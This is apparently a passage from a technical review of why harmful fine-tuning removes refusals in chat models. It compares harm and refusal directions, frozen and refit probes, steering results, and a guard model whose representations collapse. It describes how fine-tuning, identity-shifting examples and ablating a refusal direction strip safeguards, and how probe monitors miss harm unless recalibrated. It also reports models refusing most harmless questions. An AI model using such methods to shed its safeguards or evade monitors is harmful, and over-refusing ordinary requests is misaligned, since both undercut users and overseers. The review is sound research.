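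The unembedding matrix alone is the nearest counterpart to a classifier's head. If the readout begins there, a typical LoRA setup cannot change it. For example, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, applied LoRA only to the attention and feed-forward matrices. If such a model stops refusing, its last hidden states must have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or moved relative to the fixed matrix, as in the image tests with fixed heads.

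This border also places the choice of words inside the representation. Tian and colleagues examined that choice with the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. In their example from the original Llama-3.1-8B, the word "cannot" first appears as a top prediction at layer 18 of 32, and the opening "I" ranks first from layer 22. After harmful fine-tuning, the late layers predicted openings such as "Sure" and "here" instead. A probe on the last layer of the original model could therefore score well by detecting the refusal the model is about to write, without using any information about harm.

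Another option is to count all the late layers as readout. That fits the evidence from image classifiers that late layers change most, and Guo and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning breaks refusals in the last layers. But there is no agreement on where the late layers start. One could also draw the border where the model first encodes that a request is harmful. This border is the most relevant to whether the model still recognizes harm, but researchers have to find it first.

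| Border | What counts as readout | Where a refusal signal from the middle layers belongs |
|---|---|---|
| After the last layer | The unembedding matrix | Representation |
| Before the late layers | The late layers and the unembedding matrix | Representation |
| Where harm is first encoded | Everything that follows, including the refusal decision | Readout |

### A refusal signal on either side of the border

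The last column of the table matters because such a signal exists. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the last token before the model's answer. According to the summary in *HARC* by Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), removing the resulting *refusal direction* from the hidden states stops the model from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

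Suppose that a number $a$ in the middle layers tracks harm, with the same distributions as in the earlier worked example, and that a later number $r$ tracks refusal:

$$r = g\,a, \qquad \text{the model refuses if } r > 0$$

Before fine-tuning, $g = 1$. Fine-tuning sets $g$ to 0, and the refusals stop. Two researchers can measure this change correctly and still classify it differently. A refit probe on $a$ still reaches 97.7% accuracy, so a researcher who divides the model early reports readout forgetting. A refit probe on $r$ falls to 50%, so a researcher who divides the model later, and probes only where $r$ sits, reports representation forgetting.

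This mistake would be easy to make because both directions come from comparing harmful with harmless prompts. Until recently, researchers often took the refusal direction to encode harm itself.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes experiments designed to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The experiments examine two token positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows it. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction, so either could carry information about harm, refusal or both.

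Ordinary prompts are little help here, because a working model refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. The researchers therefore turned to the model's mistakes. They averaged the hidden states of refused harmful prompts into a center $\mu_{RH}$ and those of accepted harmless prompts into a center $\mu_{AH}$. Then they scored the prompts that the model had handled wrongly:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH})$$

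A harmful request that the model answered should have a positive score if the hidden state tracks harm, and a negative one if it tracks refusal. The expected signs are reversed for harmless prompts that the model refused. For instance, Llama-3 refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, although the question is about investing.

At the last instruction token, the average scores followed harm in every layer of all three models. At the last template token, they followed refusal, starting in the early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2. The researchers also tried the neighboring tokens, but only the last instruction token passed both tests in every model. Not every request matched these averages. Many of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered still scored as harmful, but others did not, so the model may have failed to recognize harm in some cases.

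Token position complicates the idea of a dividing layer. If harm is readable at the instruction's last token and refusal forms a few tokens later, part of the readout is the attention that carries information between the two positions. A probe at the template's last token could miss information about harm that is intact at the instruction, where later layers can still attend to it.

The researchers computed one direction at each position, as a difference between two averages at layer $\ell$:

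$$v^\ell_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}} \quad \text{(last instruction token)}$$

$$v^\ell_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\ell}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{accepted}} \quad \text{(last template token)}$$

They then *steered* the models by adding a direction to the hidden states while the model ran. Both directions produced refusals of harmless instructions. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of harmless instructions, and the refusal direction reached 100% at layer 11. In Qwen2 and Llama-2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

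Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different answers. They appended a question to each instruction about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful instructions did the reverse. The refusal direction mostly left the correct answers unchanged, and the researchers concluded that it carries surface signals of refusal and does not change the model's judgment of harm.

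The evidence is stronger for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. If the harmfulness direction only pushed the model toward refusing, it would have made "No" more likely, so the flip to "Certainly" is hard to explain unless the direction changed how the model judged the instruction. But the refusal direction pushes toward "No" on harmless prompts, where "No" is also the correct answer. If it also made the prompt look more harmful, the two effects would oppose each other and could hide the change in judgment. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template, after finding that it had almost no effect on the earlier tokens alone. They also had to word the question differently for different models.

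Harm may not be a single direction, either. The researchers recomputed both directions for separate categories of harmful request in Qwen2. The refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories, but the harmfulness direction for the same category averaged only 0.6. The harmfulness directions also differed in their steering effects. On requests in this category, subtracting either its own harmfulness direction or the one for adult content changed the model's verdict to "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of requests, and subtracting an average over all categories did so for 52%. A general harmfulness probe may therefore work well on some kinds of harm and poorly on others, even before any fine-tuning.

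The paper calls its results an existence proof, and its models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. But it shows that a harmfulness signal separate from refusal can be found and manipulated in the kind of model that most erosion studies use. The researchers also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests and saw little change in that signal.

### The two directions in the late layers

If harm and refusal have separate directions, a dividing layer should ideally lie where the two are easy to tell apart. Chua and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and the same two token positions. The similarity peaked around layer 12 and then dropped, and the directions were most clearly separated in layers 20 to 28. They found a similar structure in five model families.

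Some of the refusals in the Llama-3 steering results may have come from the overlap between the two directions and not from the model representing the prompt as harmful. Steering with the harmfulness direction produced the most refusals at layer 9, near the layer where the two directions are most alike in the closely related Llama-3.1.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, also found the two directions nearly independent in the deep layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But in the early layers they measured a cosine similarity of about −0.9, where Chua and colleagues saw no such opposition. The two teams had computed their directions differently. Wu and colleagues first identified the attention heads most responsible for refusal and ran each model with them on and off. They defined the recognition direction by the contrast between malicious and benign prompts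 with the heads off. For the refusal direction, they took the change that the heads make on malicious prompts and subtracted the change they make on benign ones. In terms of average hidden states, this can be rearranged as

$$v_R \propto \big(h^{\text{on}}_{\text{mal}} - h^{\text{on}}_{\text{ben}}\big) - \big(h^{\text{off}}_{\text{mal}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{ben}}\big)$$

The second bracket is the contrast that defines the recognition direction, and it has a minus sign. If switching off the heads only makes that contrast larger, the cosine is −1 whether or not early recognition works against refusal. Wu and colleagues fitted probes to these differences instead of using the averages directly, so the effect may be weaker in their data. Still, the method could partly explain the strong early opposition. The separation in late layers is more credible because two different methods found it.

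A small cosine between two directions doesn't guarantee that the model uses them independently. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding the recognition direction to a hundred prompts that had both an innocent and a sinister reading. This raised the share of prompts that the models interpreted in the sinister sense from 4% to 42% in Llama, from 27% to 74% in Mistral and from 8% to 96% in Qwen. When the models interpreted a prompt this way, Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the time, but Llama refused only 9.5% of the time and otherwise wrote dark content with a warning. Recognition therefore remained closely linked to refusal in Mistral and Qwen but not in Llama.

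The earlier steering experiments suggested nearly the reverse, since the harmfulness direction triggered refusals most readily in Llama-3 and much less in Qwen2. The model versions, prompts and ways of computing the directions all differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict. For now, "harm" and "refusal" directions from different papers are better treated as related measurements than as identical ones.

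Choosing a layer also involves a trade-off. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained to detect harm may partly detect refusal, because the harm and refusal directions lie close together. They are easier to separate in layers 20 to 29, but by then the model has already formed much of its refusal. Drawing the border between representation and readout that late means counting a refusal signal from the middle layers as representation, so damage to that signal could look like a loss of features.

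### Is there a separate safety component at all?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. They searched the weights and hidden states of five Llama and Qwen models for a part that governs safety and little else, and found none. If they are right, it may seem pointless to ask whether fine-tuning damaged the harm features or the refusal readout.

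In their weight experiments, they extracted the main directions of the difference between a base model and its chat version, then kept only the part of a later fine-tuning update that lay along those directions. The directions amplified the effects of both harmful and mathematics training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered much more for harmful training. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, keeping the top half of the directions preserved about a third of the gain in mathematics accuracy and about two fifths of the increase in harmfulness. Removing directions to reduce harmfulness also removed some of what the model had learned about mathematics.

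This result supports the view that the border between representation and readout is a choice. Safety training seems to have changed weights that serve many purposes, and nobody can identify a block of them as the refusal head.

For hidden states, Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether different prompts occupy the same dominant directions. They collected the hidden states for each set of prompts in a matrix and found the directions that account for most of its energy (the sum of its squared entries). With these directions as the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ as the numbers of columns, the overlap is

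$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top} Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

Mode subspace overlap (MSO) is 1 when one set of directions contains the other and 0 when the two sets are orthogonal. On this measure, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues took this as evidence against a distinct region for harmful prompts.

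However, two groups can overlap completely by this measure and still be easy to separate. In the earlier worked example, harmful prompts averaged +2 on one feature and benign prompts −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Squaring removes the sign, so the squared value of this feature averages 5 in both groups. If every other feature has mean zero and the same spread in both groups, the groups have identical dominant directions and an MSO of 1. A linear probe still separates them with 97.7% accuracy.

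The hidden states also came from the last token the model generated, whereas the steering experiments used the end of the user's instruction. The overlap results therefore provide very little evidence about whether a harmfulness direction exists at that earlier point.

The conference version has the narrower title *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, and its abstract describes safety as highly entangled with the model's general learning. This entanglement is a serious problem for any defense that tries to isolate a safety region of the weights, but a much smaller one for a probe, which only needs the two kinds of prompt to fall on different sides of a boundary.

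### The readout also runs over time

An image classifier produces its scores once, but each token $y_t$ of a refusal depends on the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model can abandon a refusal at any token. A dividing layer marks where the readout begins within one pass through the network, but a complete refusal takes many passes, and the hidden states at each new token also depend on what the model has already written.

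To measure how often this matters, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful coding examples and gave it 110 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. They grouped the requests by how likely the model was to begin its answer with a refusal.

| Tian and colleagues: initial probability of refusal | Requests | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
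| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

The refusal probability at the first token exceeded 0.6 for 100 of the 110 requests, but 74 of those 100 led to harmful continuations. Even in the group most likely to open with a refusal, more than two thirds of the requests ended in harmful content. A researcher who looked only at the first token would have missed this and judged the readout largely intact.

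The finding that refusal fails later in the answer comes from one model and one training set, and other training data can make it fail at the first token. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on general harmful instructions, its average probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.86 to 0.05 on a different set of requests.

Information about harm can also appear late. Chua and colleagues computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer, in models that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning. Some adversarial prompts disguised the request so well that the harmfulness signal was weak at the end of the prompt. With one such method, which rewrites the request, the signal became strong again once the model was writing the harmful answer. The refusal signal also returned, but the model kept answering. A probe on the prompt alone would have missed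 this late harmfulness signal. Similarly, an activation-patching experiment that scores only the next token would miss a refusal that starts normally and then collapses.

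## Can harmfulness still be decoded after refusal is gone?

In the chat models that researchers have probed after harmful fine-tuning, a classifier fitted to the hidden states can usually still distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, even when the model answers nearly all of the harmful ones. However, results conflict for the upper layers, and one team reports a safety model whose hidden states no longer separated the two at all.

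### Same behavior, different upper layers

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One was trained on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other on ten *identity-shifting* examples, which teach the model to see itself as a new assistant that obeys every instruction. The two versions ended up about equally unsafe. On a five-point scale, the average harmfulness of their answers rose from about 1 to about 4.5, and about three quarters of the answers received the top score.

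The team then applied frozen probes to both versions. At each layer of the original model, they computed the difference $d$ between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. They computed it like the harmfulness direction, but at the last token of the whole prompt. The probe scores a hidden state by its dot product with $d$. The team used 110 handwritten harmful requests and 110 harmless ones from Alpaca, half to compute $d$ and half for testing. A second test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test of model safety, and harmless ones from Dolly.

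In the original model, the probes worked well from about layer 14 to the end. The curve for the identity-shifted model closely followed the original. The model trained on harmful answers behaved almost the same as the identity-shifted model, and its probes also scored well just after layer 14, but their performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19.

One possible reason is that the upper-layer probes tracked refusal more than harm. Leong and colleagues used activation patching to trace the original model's computation on pairs of prompts that differed only in a few harmful words. Information from those words reached the chat template at about layer 10 and the last token of the prompt at about layer 14. The layers after that turned it into a refusal signal. This agrees with the previous section's clustering results for the same model, where hidden states at the last template token followed refusal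 only in the later layers.

The models' first answer tokens also fit this explanation. After training on harmful answers, the logit of "Sorry" fell by 10.3, and feed-forward blocks helped suppress refusal words in roughly layers 18 to 23, about where the probe failed. In the identity-shifted model, "Sorry" fell by only 5.1, and the feed-forward blocks did little to suppress refusal words. The last layers instead boosted openings such as "Here" and "To" until they outweighed the refusal signal. A probe for refusal could therefore keep working in a model that no longer refuses. On this account, the drop beyond layer 19 is a loss of refusal signal, and whether it counts as representation forgetting depends on where one puts the dividing layer.

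Leong and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the hidden states, using the average Euclidean distance between the original and fine-tuned models' states for the same prompt. Training on harmful answers moved harmful prompts much further than harmless ones. Identity-shifting moved both groups by about the same amount, and the team concluded that this shift was orthogonal to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't establish that, because if every hidden state moved by the same vector $c$, both groups would move by $\lVert c \rVert$ whether or not $c$ was orthogonal to the harmfulness direction. The unchanged probe curve is better evidence, but only where it depends on a threshold, since a uniform shift cannot affect AUROC.

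### Refit probes after 300 harmful examples

Tian and colleagues asked a similar question of three newer models. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then trained separate logistic probes on the original and fine-tuned versions at every layer. The probes used the hidden states at the final prompt token for 300 harmful and 300 benign requests from CySecBench, a collection of cybersecurity prompts that did not overlap with the fine-tuning data. The team scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation, so each prompt was tested by a probe that had not trained on it.

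| Tian and colleagues: model | ASR before | ASR after | Late-layer AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.1% | 98.5% | above 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 97.0% | above 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 97.5% | above 0.97 |

The AUROC curves before and after fine-tuning were nearly identical, although the ASR on 198 HarmBench cybersecurity requests had risen by at least 66 points in each model. For the probed prompts, a linear probe detected no loss of the distinction between harmful and benign in the late layers. Tian and colleagues caution that, because each model had its own probe, the result shows that the information was available but not that the original safety mechanism was intact. It is also unclear whether safety training put the information there, since base models without such training separate harmful prompts from benign ones almost as well.

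In the same experiments, the fine-tuned models could still refuse, and they refused harmless questions far more often than before. On 249 harmless questions that sound alarming, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.8% before harmful fine-tuning and 62.7% after it. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate rose from 7.6% to 75.9%. These were everyday questions and the harmful requests were about code, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Even so, the models answered nearly every request for malicious code and refused most of these harmless questions, so their refusals no longer followed the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that a probe can find in their hidden states.

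Tian and colleagues also identified neurons whose activity helped a probe detect harm in the original model, between about 1,500 and 4,500 in each of five models. After harmful fine-tuning, between 43.7% and 55.2% of these neurons were less active on harmful requests, which the team describes as extensive attenuation. But about half would have become less active even if fine-tuning had changed their activity in no particular direction. The percentages alone are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning suppressed the neurons because of their role in detecting harm, though the size of the decreases might support a different conclusion.

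### Harm at the end of the instruction

Both of these experiments took hidden states from the end of the whole prompt, where refusal and harm are hard to separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests the last token of the user's instruction, where harm was most clearly readable. The researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, then scored harmful requests that were not in the training data. The score was the same difference in cosine similarity that they used in their clustering experiments, averaged over all layers. The models began to accept the requests, but the average score hardly changed, even with 400 training examples. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had little effect on the models' internal judgment of harm.

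This is weaker evidence than a probe's accuracy would be, because the published comparison covers only harmful requests. In the earlier worked example, this would show that $\mu_H$ stayed in place, but it does not measure $\mu_B$. If fine-tuning had moved harmless prompts toward the harmful group, the two groups could have merged without changing the score for harmful requests. An average over all layers can also hide a moderate loss confined to the upper layers, where Leong and colleagues found a loss.

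A second experiment in the paper's appendix partly answers the first of these objections. The researchers took hidden states at the last token of the chat template and computed the difference between harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted and harmless requests that it had always accepted. Adding this difference to the hidden states of other harmless requests in the middle layers caused refusals at a high rate, much like adding the refusal direction from before fine-tuning. The effect weakened slightly with more training examples. If the model processed the two groups in the same way, the difference should be mostly noise, so something related to refusal still separated them even though the model was answering both.

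### Why a frozen probe can fail where a refit probe succeeds

Leong and colleagues' frozen probes failed in the upper layers, but Tian and colleagues' refit probes succeeded there. Both results can be correct if harmful fine-tuning rotated the direction that separates the groups.

In the earlier worked example, the averages of the two groups lie four standard deviations apart on one feature. Suppose the hidden state has many other features with the same spread, none of them related to harm. Fine-tuning now turns the harm direction by an angle $\theta$ toward one of these other features and leaves everything else alone. Along the old direction, the gap between the groups shrinks from 4 to $4\cos\theta$, so

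$$\text{frozen-probe accuracy} = \Phi(2\cos\theta), \qquad \text{frozen-probe AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A refit probe simply turns with the direction and loses nothing.

| Rotation | Frozen-probe accuracy | Frozen-probe AUROC | Refit-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| 35° | 94.9% | 0.990 | 97.7% |
| 70° | 75.3% | 0.833 | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 0.500 | 97.7% |

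Small rotations of the harm direction have almost no effect on probe performance, which matches experimental results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied harmfulness probes from base models in four families to two successors of each, a chat model and a model distilled for reasoning. The probes kept a similar AUROC even though the harm direction had rotated by up to 35°.

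Harmful fine-tuning can turn the harmfulness direction much further. Tian and colleagues compared the direction before and after training and found an average angle of 54.4° across five models, with 69° for Llama-3.1-8B and 72° for Llama-3.2-3B. In the simple example, angles of that size would ruin a frozen probe. Both Llama models are among the three where the refit probe stayed above 0.97, so information about harmfulness can evidently survive a large change of direction.

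A frozen probe may still work when the angle is large, though. The gap between the groups along the old direction is the length of the new difference vector times $\cos\theta$. If fine-tuning adds a new difference between the groups without removing the old one, the vector gets longer as it turns. At 70°, it would have to be almost three times as long for the old probe to work as well as before. Tian and colleagues do not give frozen-probe scores for these models, so we can't tell from the angles alone how much of the old separation remained.

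Frozen probes have held up better in some newer tests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports tests on six models fine-tuned on small numbers of examples. In the Llama models, the frozen probes' AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997, compared with 0.958 to 0.973 for cross-validated probes on the original models. Across all six models at one training dose, the frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. The researchers tested the frozen probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them, which probably inflates the scores. With thousands of features, a probe can fit quirks of individual prompts, and those quirks may survive fine-tuning too.

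The old threshold did much worse than the old direction. Its accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cells of the experimental grid, and in the worst cases it was no better than guessing. A feature translation would produce this pattern, because it would keep the groups in the right order but shift them relative to the fixed threshold. Setting a new threshold from benign prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97% on test sets of 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The lowest of these are below the 67% that would come from calling every prompt harmful. A company that monitors fine-tuned models with an old probe would therefore need to recalibrate it, and benign examples might not be enough.

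Leong and colleagues scored their probes by both AUROC and F1, which depends on a fixed threshold. A translation can lower F1 but leaves AUROC unchanged, because it adds the same amount, $d \cdot c$, to every prompt's score. A fall in AUROC requires something else, such as rotation, groups moving closer together, or more spread along the old direction. Their distance measurements are consistent with any of these, since they show how far harmful prompts moved but not in which direction.

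Rotation is only one candidate, because the two experiments differed in much more than whether the probe was refitted:

- Llama-2-7B-Chat is an older model with unusually heavy safety training, and Tian and colleagues did not test it.
- The harmful requests for the first probes covered many kinds of harm and the benign ones came from Alpaca, whereas the later probes only had to sort cybersecurity prompts.
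- A difference of means is also a cruder probe than logistic regression, which can exploit a small but consistent difference that the means barely register. It might have done worse in the upper layers even if Leong and colleagues had refitted it.

The number of training examples also differed, ten in one case and 300 in the other, but this makes the conflict harder to explain. More harmful examples should damage the features more, yet the probe failed on the model trained on ten. Leong and colleagues report results only for the frozen probe. Refitting it on their fine-tuned model would show whether the upper layers had lost the distinction or only represented it differently.

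### A safety classifier with nothing left to decode

The most extreme report of lost features comes from *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026). Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three *guard models*, which are language models trained to screen the inputs of other models, on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. In the smallest, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and the similarity of the final layer to the original, measured by CKA, reportedly fell to zero.

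The team also measured how far apart the harmful and benign groups were in each model. Their Fisher score divides the distance between the two average hidden states by the spread within the groups:

$$\text{Fisher score} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma_{\text{benign}}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a group's average distance from its own center.

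| Hossain and colleagues: measure | Granite Guardian, before → after | LlamaGuard-3, before → after | WildGuard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Ambiguous answers | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Distance between group averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| CKA with the original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

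Hossain and colleagues did not report a refit probe. Their Fisher score partly substitutes for one because they recomputed the averages from the fine-tuned model's hidden states, so translating or rotating all the hidden states could not have lowered it. If the zeros are correct, fine-tuning did not merely move the distinction between harmful and harmless inputs elsewhere in Granite Guardian, as it may have in the Llama models.

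But the zeros suggest a more general failure than a loss of harmfulness. Linear CKA is zero only if no feature of the new hidden states correlates with any feature of the old ones across the test prompts. Hossain and colleagues used 64 prompts, and with so few, chance correlations alone keep the score well above zero. For two sets of unrelated random hidden states with $d$ features and $n$ prompts, the standard formula gives about

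$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n}$$

which is 0.97 for 2,000 features and 64 prompts. Even a model with completely scrambled features should therefore not score 0.00. A model that produced the same final hidden state for every prompt would, provided the software returns zero when it has to divide zero by zero. Such a model would also have a distance and a Fisher score of zero. A numerical error in the fine-tuned model or in the analysis could produce the same row of zeros.

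The model's answers also point to a general breakdown. It complied with none of the harmful prompts, before or after fine-tuning. All its answers after fine-tuning counted as ambiguous, and Hossain and colleagues describe them as incoherent and off-topic. A model in this state probably no longer represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, or even between a cake recipe and a tax question. That would literally be representation forgetting, but it is a different problem from a chat model fluently explaining what it used to refuse. Refitting one probe for harm and another for an unrelated property, such as the prompt's topic, could show whether the loss is specific to harm or total.

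The behavioral test was small and not well suited to guard models. The team used keywords to sort the answers to 20 harmful prompts into refusals, compliance and ambiguous answers. The original LlamaGuard-3 refused one prompt and gave 18 ambiguous answers. It is a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, so a search for refusal phrases may miss correct verdicts. Its refusal rate rose after fine-tuning, although the paper counts it among the models that fine-tuning degraded.

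The hidden-state measurements used 80 prompts, 40 per group, but the benign group contained only 20 different questions. The reported distances are also inconsistent. The results table gives 12.19 for the original Granite Guardian and 0.00 for the fine-tuned one, whereas a plot of the same layer gives 20.39 and 0.04. Both pairs of distances show a near-total collapse, so the discrepancy doesn't undo the finding, but it makes the exact numbers hard to trust. Hossain and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with an added penalty on changes to safety-related directions. That version kept a CKA of 0.98, so the data alone did not make the collapse inevitable.

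Hossain and colleagues attribute the collapse to specialization. They argue that a guard model concentrates its safety knowledge in a few directions, which makes it efficient but easy to destroy. As evidence, they report that 77% of the total change in Granite Guardian's hidden states fell within 32 safety-related directions. But they chose these directions partly because the test prompts varied most along them, so any large disturbance would tend to show up there. The share was also 65% for WildGuard, which had no such collapse.

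WildGuard's results look more like those of the chat models. Its refusals fell from seven of the 20 prompts to one, while its Fisher score rose slightly because the spread within the groups shrank more than the distance between them. Hossain and colleagues attribute this failure to the computation that turns the features into a decision, which would make it readout forgetting. The same benign data may therefore have damaged the readout in WildGuard, while damaging nearly everything in another guard model.

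## What does a successful probe prove?

After harmful fine-tuning, a probe can often still separate harmful prompts from benign ones. A high AUROC doesn't establish on its own that the representation of harm survived and only the readout broke. The probe may be detecting the vocabulary of the harmful prompts, or a distinction the model already made before any safety training. Even if the probe detects a real harm signal, the model may never have used it to decide when to refuse, in which case the signal's survival wouldn't explain why the refusals stopped.

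### Survival compared with what?

In the image classifiers that Davari and colleagues tested, refit probes kept most of their accuracy on the old task. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) objected that some of this accuracy had never depended on learning the old task. A network trained only on cats and cars learns edges and textures that a probe can use to separate birds from boats. If the network then learns birds and boats and later forgets everything specific to them, a probe will still separate them about as well as it could before the network learned them.

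Hess and colleagues therefore divide what the network lost by what it had gained:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{r_{\text{learned}} - r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{learned}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{before}}$ is the accuracy before training on the task, $r_{\text{learned}}$ the accuracy just after it, and $r_{\text{later}}$ the accuracy after further tasks. A score of 1 means the whole gain is lost. They trained a network on 19 successive tasks of five image classes each. The representation forgot less than the output did in absolute terms, but both lost nearly everything they had gained, except on the first few tasks. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on other images, and the probe's accuracy again soon fell to its pre-task level.

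The exception matters because the refit-probe results from Davari and colleagues all concerned a first task. To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained more networks on the same sequence, each with one task left out. Just after a task, probe accuracy on it was 12 to 23 points higher in the network that had learned it than in the one that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the gap was at most 2.3 points for each of the first nine tasks. So the network had kept almost nothing from each of those tasks that it could not have learned from the others.

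Before safety training, a chat model is pretrained on a huge amount of text, some of it about poisons and burglary, so a probe could already score high at that stage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested this by fitting new probes to three base models, two OLMo 2 and one Llama, and to their aligned versions, using identical input tokens. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned ones. The paper concludes that the separability that survives harmful fine-tuning is a property of the pretrained representation.

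At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, probe AUROC was 0.944 for the base model and 0.972 for the aligned model, a gain of 0.028. Suppose a refit probe scored 0.950 after harmful fine-tuning. The drop of 0.022 would be small in absolute terms, but relative forgetting would be 0.022/0.028, or 79%. The actual figure is unknown because the researchers applied frozen probes to the fine-tuned models instead of refitting them. It would also be hard to measure, because with 200 prompts per class, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, which is large relative to the gain.

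The small gain somewhat understates what post-training added, because AUROC has little room to rise near 1. At layer 14, the probe ranked half as many harmful–benign pairs in the wrong order after post-training (2.8%, down from 5.6%). If the scores are normally distributed, the distance between the two groups' means grew from about 2.2 to 2.7 standard deviations. Most of the separation still existed before alignment. The base models also had to process a chat template that probably meant little to them, which may have lowered their scores. They lacked all instruction training as well as safety training. A base model fine-tuned on the same harmful data would be a closer counterpart to the networks with a task left out.

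### The order survives but the threshold fails

As the previous section described, frozen probes on six eroded models still ranked prompts fairly well, but their old thresholds often failed. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also reports how far the scores moved in each of the 72 cases. It measures this as the absolute change in the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the original scores. The further the scores moved, the worse the old threshold tended to do, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

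If the mean scores for harmful and benign prompts are 2.7 standard deviations apart, as in the aligned Llama, a threshold halfway between them classifies 91% of prompts correctly. If a feature translation then lowers every score by two standard deviations, the same threshold still passes nearly all benign prompts but catches only 26% of harmful ones, and accuracy drops to 63%. The AUROC stays at 0.972. In the six models, the AUROC fell as low as 0.750, so translation is probably not the whole explanation in every case.

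The researchers tested unseen prompts only on Llama, where the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942. Setting a new threshold from benign prompts raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 60% to 71%. This is close to the most one could expect from a threshold that allows only about 5% false alarms. If the AUROC is 0.88 and scores are normally distributed, a threshold set at exactly 5% false alarms would give 73%.

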